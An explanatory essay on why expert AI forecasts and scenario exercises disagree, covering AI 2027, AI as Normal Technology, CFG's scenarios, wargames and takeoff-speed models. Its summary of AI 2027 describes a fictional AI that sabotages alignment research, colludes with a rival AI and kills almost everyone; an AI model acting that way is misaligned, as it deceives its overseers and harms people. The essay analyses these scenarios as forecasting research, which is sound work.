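# Why expert AI scenarios disagree, and what the disagreement shows

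## What AI scenario exercises are and what each kind can show

An AI scenario exercise is an organised attempt to describe how artificial intelligence may develop and what may follow from it. Governments use these exercises to test policies against unfamiliar futures. Research institutes and forecasters use them to estimate when developments will happen, to train officials or to warn of dangers. A scenario describes one possible course of events, not necessarily the one its authors think most likely. A forecast gives a probability or an estimate for a defined outcome by a defined date. Many exercises contain both, and readers easily confuse them.

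Experts on AI have published accounts of its future that cannot all come true. Two widely read ones appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) describes an imaginary American company that automates its own AI research and, by the end of 2027, has systems that surpass people at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which changed economies gradually. Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none, as they report in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their longer-term forecasts differ widely. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave even odds that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would exist by 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected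 people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Expert AI scenarios may disagree because the experts have different evidence, start from different assumptions, or are answering different questions without noticing. To tell these explanations apart, readers need to know a few terms and what each kind of exercise can establish.

Much of the difference between published scenarios is in three variables. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Actor count is the number of companies or states close enough to the front to affect the outcome. Deployment pace is how quickly an existing capability comes into wide use and changes the economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning, but a common working definition is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial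 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses a very similar definition. The joint essay uses "strong AGI" for more capable systems, which learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans.

### Five kinds of exercise

A single written scenario follows one course of events from the present to an ending. *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its five authors wrote one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. The result is a dated sequence of causes and effects, so a critic can dispute each step. Authors can also learn from failing to write a scenario they find plausible. Eli Lifland, one of the five, recalls in the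 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team tried to write a happy ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to make the AI safe, but had trouble producing one that seemed realistic to them. Their difficulty is informative, though it partly reflects their own view of geopolitics.

The chain as a whole is always improbable. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire in *AI 2027*. He also described the opposite problem, which is that an author who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave out every startling event. If the chance of such an event is 3 per cent in any given month, the chance of at least one over three years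 is about 67 per cent. Some of the detail in a scenario is therefore filler. The large features of *AI 2027* are best guesses, and readers can judge it on those: the approximate date, whether the systems come to pursue goals of their own, and how far the government steps in.

To build a set of scenarios, analysts list factors they consider both important and uncertain. They combine different outcomes of those factors, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write up a handful of the rest as contrasting stories. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating the method, describes the purpose as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five futures, from a slowdown to a takeoff, in which to test a policy. A policy that works in all five is robust to the factors that vary between them,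 but it may still fail because of a factor left off the list. Its success also doesn't show how likely any of the five futures is. *Polyscene* adds that workshops usually produce only three to five narratives, and that the first assumption someone proposes can pull every narrative towards it.

In a wargame, people play governments, companies or their advisers. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements: players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which Predd, Chessen and Smith describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025), fit that definition loosely. Participants receive an acute crisis and work out its implications in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. Girven, of the same programme, counts 52 runs of nine crises in a two-hour format, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen players a run.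 The exercises produce a record of what people chose and how they argued for it. That record can support a claim that officials in a given position overlooked a particular problem. It cannot show how probable the crisis was, because the designers supplied the crisis. In another report from the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs with 119 participants. All ten began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, so they cannot show how likely such a release is. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook* (2024), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, states that wargaming "does not serve predictive purposes".

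Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect numerical judgements from selected people. The organisers write questions, choose respondents, and combine the answers, sometimes after letting respondents see and discuss each other's views. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues review, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. These dates are good evidence of what the respondents believed, but it is harder to say whether the respondents were right, since nobody has a track record on AGI. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) notes that organisers of small panels pick members for a purpose instead of sampling them, so a consensus may reflect group dynamics.

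A quantitative model derives its results from stated equations. Its inputs are measured trends, such as growth in the computing power that developers use to train AI, and guesses at quantities nobody has measured. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model estimated when developers would have as much computing power as certain benchmarks based on the brain, and it put the median arrival of AGI at around 2050. That date depends on the equations and inputs being right. Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to the biological estimates move the date by decades, and that analysts who used newer trends in similar models got central estimates around 2030. A model is most useful for finding out which assumption most affects the result.

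### When two futures contradict each other

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of the method, distinguishes predictive scenarios, which describe what will happen, from explorative ones, which describe what can happen, and normative ones, which describe how to reach a chosen goal. *AI 2027* is predictive, and its stated goal was accuracy. The British set is explorative. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project published a normative scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task) until 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and says superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the two governments had not delayed it. A person can consistently endorse both documents, even though the dates in their titles are thirteen years apart.

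Explorative scenarios cannot contradict each other, because each describes only what could happen, and several different futures can be possible at once. The Government Office for Science even expects the real future to include elements of all five of its scenarios.

Even in a predictive scenario, the date in the title may differ from the authors' forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the authors' modal, or most likely, year, but their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were later. Suppose someone gives 5 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, and spreads the other half over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median to 2028 before publication. The team kept the date because 2027 was still his modal year and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing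 AI 2027*, because it "would be annoying to change".

Differences between probabilities are harder to reconcile. If one forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance of happening by a certain date and another gives it 20 per cent, nobody can hold both views at once. A single outcome will not show who judged better, but a series of them will. One common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not; the second scores 0.64 and 0.04. The comparison works only if both forecasts are about the same event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment, and the start of its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts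 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### How analysts build a set of scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has described in unusual detail how it builds its scenarios. Its team began with 25 candidate parameters (the published tables list 22), choosing those that could change large decisions about policy, investment or research. The team gave each parameter a threshold. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold.

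The team then cut the list to nine core parameters that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It removed "upstream" factors, which matter mainly through their influence on something else, and "downstream" factors, which mainly follow from something else. It kept "clear front-runner", meaning one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. It removed "discontinuous take-off", a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, as upstream. It removed "quick AI uptake", meaning more than a billion weekly users, as downstream, reasoning that uptake depends on capability, competition and safety. The grid therefore varied actor count directly, takeoff speed only through whether AI can automate research, and deployment pace not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor regard adoption as the main brake on AI's effects, so they would presumably have drawn a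 different grid.

Next the team treated every core parameter as a yes-or-no matter and generated all combinations. Nine such parameters give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. To thin them out it looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and rejected those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Every rejected pair removes 128 worlds, a quarter of the total, so each judgement carries a lot of weight. Three of them show how different the grounds could be:

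- A clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China went out, unless an international agreement was in force. This is close to pure logic: an American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China.
- An escalating arms race without automated AI research went out as unrealistic. This is a claim about how states behave, and anyone who thinks governments might race on expectations alone would put those worlds back.
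- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went out wherever no large-scale misuse followed. The Centre says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy, and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios.

The team sorted what remained into about ten groups, merging worlds whose differences would not change a decision, and drafted a year-by-year story for each. Twenty experts commented on the drafts, which led to changes such as a second ending for the arms-race story, with a long stand-off instead of open conflict. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the twenty, and the Centre also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper bound for its own. Agreement between the two exercises is therefore not independent evidence.

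The finished study, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), arranges five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, and gives each more than one ending. Speed had earlier been dropped as a separate parameter, but it became one of the two main axes. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it, so readers can learn something about its priorities from how many of the five scenarios end badly, but not how likely a bad outcome is.

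The British government's scientists used a similar technique for the first edition of their scenarios. They took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. A consistency check left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

### Three tests for a disagreement

Evidence is anything a person has observed or read that bears on a claim. If two experts disagree because one has seen more evidence, the gap should shrink once each has seen what the other has. This is hard to test fully in AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on how much AI already speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures, belong to AI developers.

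A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. A disagreement that comes from different priors should persist after the two sides share their evidence, at least until there is a great deal of it. The *AI 2027* team attributes its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor to different priors. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement that makes most arguments from present limitations irrelevant. But persistence alone doesn't prove that a disagreement comes from priors, since the two sides may have failed to take in each other's evidence, or may still mean different things by the same words.

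Framing is the wording and format of a question, not its subject. If framing causes the gap between forecasts, the gap should disappear when everyone answers the same question, with the same event, date, definitions and response format. This test can also show that two people were forecasting different events.

Real disputes mix the three. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench, a test of AI systems on machine-learning research tasks, as important evidence of how near automated AI research is. Narayanan and Kapoor know the same results but give them less weight, because they doubt that high scores on such tests mean the underlying job will be easy to automate. The two sides also differ over the concept of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so in their view a laboratory could not build it by scaling up language models alone. If both sides answered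 the same question, that part of the disagreement would go away and the rest would remain. Sarma and colleagues believe that what remains is generally large. They report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. That points towards priors, though they offer it as an observation and give no measurement.

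People may also differ in what they value, and none of the three tests will remove that difference. An official and a venture capitalist can accept identical forecasts and still want opposite policies, because one gives more weight to security and the other to innovation.

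## Where published AI scenarios agree and where they split

Scenario writers can assume a takeoff speed, a number of actors or a pace of deployment at the start, or they can derive it from something else in the story. An exercise provides no evidence about a variable that its writers assumed. The table compares *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2040* with three other exercises. *The future of AI* is a set of five scenarios published online by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). *AI Pathways* is a pair of scenarios from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. RAND's *Pivots and Pathways on the Road to Artificial General Intelligence Futures* (2025), by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury, offers a scheme for classifying futures, which Sarma and colleagues mention in their review.

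| Exercise | Date | Purpose | Takeoff speed | Actor count | Deployment pace | Probability attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Predict | Fast: nine months from automated coding to superintelligence. Mostly assumed; a model helped to space the milestones | One American leader, with a Chinese rival months behind. Assumed | Fast. Derived from capability | Not to the story; the authors forecast dates separately |
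| *AI as Normal Technology* | April 2025 | Argue for a view of AI | No explosion. Derived from bottlenecks outside the laboratory | – | Gradual. Derived from earlier technologies | No |
| CFG's five scenarios | July 2025 | Test policies | Gradual in two, fast in three. Assumed | Varies from concentrated to dispersed. Assumed | Varies. Mostly derived from capability and competition | No, by choice |
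| Foresight Institute: Tool AI | Undated | Widen the debate | None: AI keeps limited agency. Assumed | – | – | No; separate forecasting questions |
| Foresight Institute: d/acc | Undated | Widen the debate | – | Many. Assumed | – | No; separate forecasting questions |
| *Pivots and Pathways* | October 2025 | Classify futures | Varies. Assumed | Varies, as centralisation of ownership. Assumed | – | No; takes arrival dates as given |
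| AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Recommend | Slow, by treaty. Chosen as a goal | Several companies in several countries. Chosen as a goal | Very fast. Derived from an economic model | No |

Every exercise that specifies the number of actors assumes that number from the start. Authors mostly infer the pace of deployment from how capable the AI is or, in Narayanan and Kapoor's case, from how slowly earlier technologies spread.

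Exercises for officials and social groups also tend to vary speed, as the Government Office for Science's five futures do. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington for which the organisers prepared one slow and one fast version of 2030 for leaders from unions, industry and civil society. The organisers drew partly on capability scenarios that the OECD had published in February.

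### The story of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster with AI assistants than they would with human researchers alone. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its newest model. A month later, OpenBrain has AI that can do the work of its best programmers, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research. *AI 2027* says this year of progress could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

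Agent-4 has acquired goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company's managers. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese rival two months behind.

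Lifland summarises both endings on AXRP. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs successors that share its goals, governments hand more and more decisions to them, and robots begin building robots in 2028. American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace deal that serves only themselves, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its next systems turn out to share human goals. The developers have only a few months to check this, and Lifland says all the authors agree that the developers could not have been very confident of it.

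Both endings have the same actors and takeoff up to October 2027. Whether humanity survives then depends on a committee vote and on whether a hurried technical fix works, so a reader could accept every assumption in the table's first row and still not know which ending to expect.

The team's choices of takeoff speed and number of actors were also hard to revise, because moving the takeoff by a year or halving its speed would have meant rewriting much of the story. The published forecasts therefore mainly explain the team's reasoning. The team gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely.

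### CFG's ten endings

One of CFG's two axes runs from gradual progress to fast progress driven by automated research, and the other from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. CFG admits that it has not defined the axes precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate. Every scenario has two endings:

- In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data. One ending is a "bright winter" in which a huge training run disappoints, investors leave and cheap, useful AI spreads anyway. In the other, "decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research collective removes its safeguards. Automated hacking follows.
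- In *Big AI*, a few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision. A European competitor and open models keep the market fairly competitive in "the agent economy". In "silicon blackmail" there is no such alternative, and the companies threaten to leave the European Union over its regulations.
- In *Diplomacy*, dangerous incidents push governments to cooperate. They either create a worldwide licensing system, which makes AI safe but lets a few licensed firms corner the market, or lose trust in one another and go back to competing.
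- In *Arms Race*, the American and Chinese states compete directly. The result is an invasion of Taiwan or a long stand-off.
- In *Take-off*, automated research leads to superintelligence. People lose control of it in one ending. CFG revised the other after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive models, and in that version developers are spread more widely around the world.

*Big AI* and *AI 2027* describe nearly the same world in early 2026. In both, AI agents speed up AI research by about 50 per cent, although CFG compares this with the systems of 2024 and *AI 2027* compares it with having no AI help. In *AI 2027*, the agents then become good at choosing which experiments to run, and research accelerates sharply. In *Big AI*, they still cannot come up with promising hypotheses, and their owners concentrate on selling products. A measured speed-up of 50 per cent would therefore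 fit either scenario. Evidence on whether AI can choose good research questions would do more to tell them apart.

*Big AI* also shows that the number of developers is not enough to judge how competitive a market is. Five companies lead the market, but in "silicon blackmail" they are rumoured to have quietly divided it among themselves. Customers have little more choice than they would with one supplier.

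CFG's numbers illustrate its assumptions about speed without testing them. CFG picked a growth rate for the largest training run to suit each story, starting at 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*. Slow adoption is a baseline assumption of *Plateau*, although CFG had dropped adoption as a separate parameter. CFG chose not to give probabilities, but its takeaways include the claim that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The five stories cannot support that claim, because CFG selected them partly for being thought-provoking.

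### Futures written as goals

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers drew on expert interviews and several rounds of comments to write *AI Pathways*, which details two futures that people often mention but rarely describe. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own, and society gets many of the benefits it might have expected from AGI. The d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway relies on local initiative and on technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

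A reader's comment on the Foresight Institute's announcement quotes the report as saying that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The project's team replied that people mostly saw it as an interim solution that would leave open the option of building AGI later. The experts were describing the future they wanted, which may differ from the one they expected.

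*AI 2040* reverses *AI 2027* on two of the three variables. Its six authors propose that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, with "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI openly, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their safety work. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The team's forecast for a world without a deal has changed much less, and still has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

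Deployment remains extremely fast even under this treaty. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, that economic growth in the scenario roughly doubles every year and that only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A footnote quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement appears to put the growth of world output during the 2030s at about 200-fold, or roughly 70 per cent a year on average. Kokotajlo's team calls this a slowdown, but it is far faster than the change Narayanan and Kapoor expect without a treaty.

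### What the two opposing teams agree on

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, drafted the joint essay that appeared in Asterisk in November 2025, and both teams edited it until they felt it represented their views. It contains eleven points of agreement. The first five are mostly forecasts:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. People will move to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs, and industries will adopt it gradually. The authors give no date.
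- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal.
- AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029 AI may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year people will still do most jobs.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet. This also has no date.

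The other six concern policy and include no dates. Both teams say that alignment is unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems. They want developers to be open about safety and accept independent audits, and they want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous, though only one team expects rapid improvement.

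Some of the forecasts are worded so loosely that people with very different expectations could agree with them. Someone who gives benchmark saturation by 2028 a 20 per cent chance and someone who gives it 90 per cent can both call it possible. The *AI 2027* authors accept the point about strong AGI and 2029 "only barely", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon. A footnote also weakens the first point by adding that the *AI 2027* authors think AI could stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, when research accelerates in their scenario.

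Events have already contradicted one expectation that both teams shared. They did not think AI would be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Their expectation that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until strong AGI existed now looks doubtful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. During Lifland's 2026 interview on AXRP, the host gave the latest figure as 14 hours and said that METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure further progress. This fits the forecast about benchmarks, which is holding up well so far.

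The main remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI automates AI research. The *AI 2027* team expects a burst of rapid improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from the real world, which arrives slowly however good the software is. They have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it improves its own successors in a continuing loop. The teams also differ over how long AI will remain unreliable at everyday tasks. The *AI 2027* team expects a fix within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will probably take much longer. The *AI 2027* team also considers alignment essential for strong AGI because it expects other means of control to fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them.

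### How independent the exercises are

Agreement between forecasters is stronger evidence when they could have made different mistakes. Suppose five teams each estimate the arrival of AGI with a typical error of ten years. If their errors are independent, the average of the five estimates has a typical error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 years. If the correlation between any two teams' errors is 0.8, the average has a typical error of 10 × √(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 9.2 years, which is hardly better than a single estimate.

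AI forecasting teams share people as well as data. Besides Kokotajlo and Lifland, CFG consulted Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model is influential, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which researches computing trends. CFG staff also met informally and regularly with other scenario writers to criticise one another's drafts. Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments and rely heavily on Davidson's model, METR's measurements and Epoch AI's figures. *AI 2027* uses METR's trend to forecast automated coding, and CFG uses a METR benchmark to describe how far AI has automated research. A flaw in METR's tasks could mislead all three teams.

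Sarma and colleagues cite "an independent European policy assessment" as further support for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But RAND published that assessment itself, and its authors include Bengüsü Özcan and Daan Juijn, who also worked on CFG's scenarios. It also reviewed the same evidence, so it adds little independent support.

*AI Pathways* has a more separate group of contributors, since none of the 26 people the Foresight Institute lists is among the experts CFG names. But it cannot confirm anyone's dates, because it describes what could happen under certain choices. The joint essay is stronger evidence where it is specific, because its authors had already argued publicly for opposing views. Its policy points may be the most useful part, because both teams support them whichever forecast turns out to be right.

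### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement over AGI into three cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger issue. The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by giving existing kinds of AI more computing power and data. People who think they can point out that performance has improved predictably as training runs have grown by several orders of magnitude. Sceptics reply that current systems lack a good model of the world and reason poorly about causes, and that developers may use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from systems whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. If those systems handle unfamiliar problems much better than their predecessors, the case for scaling becomes stronger.

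The diffusion crux, which is close to deployment pace, is how quickly AGI would transform the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level at important tasks. A person can expect both fast takeoff and slow diffusion, with AI advancing rapidly inside laboratories while most of the economy changes little.

The review uses these answers to define three types of expert. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly through more computing power. "Paradigm shift advocates" think developers need new methods, and their dates for AGI range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology but expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later.

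The types do not always fit real people. Sarma and colleagues use *AI 2027* as their main example of scaling maximalism, the view that better algorithms matter little compared with more computing power. But *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms. In its scenario, computing power grows at its normal rate during 2027 while AI systems doing research speed up algorithmic progress tenfold and then fiftyfold. An experiment that showed diminishing returns to larger training runs would hurt a scaling maximalist's case more than the case made in *AI 2027*.

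This mismatch is also a reason to check the review's details. Language models wrote most of its first draft, and the human authors say they corrected invented references and confused concepts. At least one confusion remains, because the review gives two definitions of "high-level machine intelligence", the term behind the 2047 survey date. One is machines that outperform people at every task, and the other is machines that do most professions as well as a typical person. The second is much easier to meet, so a reader who applied it to the survey would misunderstand what the respondents forecast.

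The three cruxes do not include how many actors control advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues ask why experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and how fast its effects will follow, and they leave comparisons of national AI capabilities outside their scope. They mention centralisation of ownership only in a sentence about *Pivots and Pathways*, which takes the dates as given and classifies futures. Two experts could therefore agree on capability, diffusion and takeoff, yet one could expect a single company to control superintelligence while the other expects a dozen rivals in several countries.

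## Takeoff speed: how small differences in assumptions produce different futures

Takeoff speed has two common definitions, and people who use different ones can appear to disagree when they do not. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and as fast otherwise.

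Christiano's slow takeoff would still be very fast by historical standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. The same takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. This would happen if AI just short of human level doubled world output between 2028 and 2032, and a company then got from human-level AI to superintelligence in three months. A gradual takeoff could also come soon and be dangerous. Christiano has long expected a gradual takeoff, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

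Mathematical models of takeoff usually address the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and chips stayed fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-sustaining acceleration", a term that covers even a modest speed-up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a more dramatic speed-up, in which years of progress happen in months or less. Both concepts are closer to Bostrom's definition than to Christiano's, because neither refers to the economy.

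### The feedback loop and its equation

AI systems do some of the research that improves AI software. Better software makes the systems more capable or more efficient, so the same chips can do more research, which improves the software again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can put an improved system to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

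The workforce in this loop could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems. It also doesn't measure how much progress these researchers would make, because they might duplicate one another's work or run out of easy ideas.

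Economists describe both problems with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

Here A is the level of software, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. The exponent a describes how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if a is below 1, progress less than doubles because some of them duplicate work. The exponent b describes how much harder new ideas become to find. When b is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage improvements.

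If people do all the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt = A^(1+a−b), and dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(a−b). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so progress speeds up if a is larger than b, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller.

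Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. The table shows what happens next for three values of a−b.

| a − b | Length of fifth doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| −0.3 | 13.8 months | 47 months | 182 months |

These cases are indistinguishable for the first six months. The slowest case takes twice as long as the fastest to complete five doublings, a 32-fold improvement. It takes five times as long to complete ten, roughly a thousandfold improvement, which is 15 years compared with three. In the fastest case, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation gives an infinite value of A after about 46 months. The slowest case has not quite finished its fifth doubling by then.

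The equation implies that capability becomes infinite in a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this result to the assumption that every improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, growth may be faster than exponential for a while, but capability will remain finite.

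The minimum could matter long before growth approaches infinity. In the top row of the table, the twentieth doubling would take 13 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers would have to either get several doublings from each training run or improve models without retraining them. Ord thinks growth could plausibly begin at the present human-driven rate, speed up as AI shortens the loop, continue at a steady but much higher rate, and then level off as the software approaches some limit.

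He also points out that progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo ratings, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. Two people can therefore agree on everything AI systems have done and still disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

### Estimates close to the threshold

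Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper argues that an intelligence explosion is possible, but gives no probability. It recommends that governments prepare, first by requiring developers to report how far they have automated their own research.

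The paper takes its estimates of a and b from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of the ratio a/b run from 1.2 to 1.9, and a ratio above 1 means that progress accelerates. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the three areas gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The ratio of a to b determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If both numbers were half as large, the ratio would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

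An a of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, although the paper lists duplicated effort among the obstacles. One possible reason is that computing power grew at the same time as the research workforce. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to better software in the estimates may have come from more chips, in which case the true ratio is lower. They also say it could be higher, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

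*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power.

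Improving either efficiency or capability alone is not enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. With the values Tadepalli uses, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, developers have to spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks.

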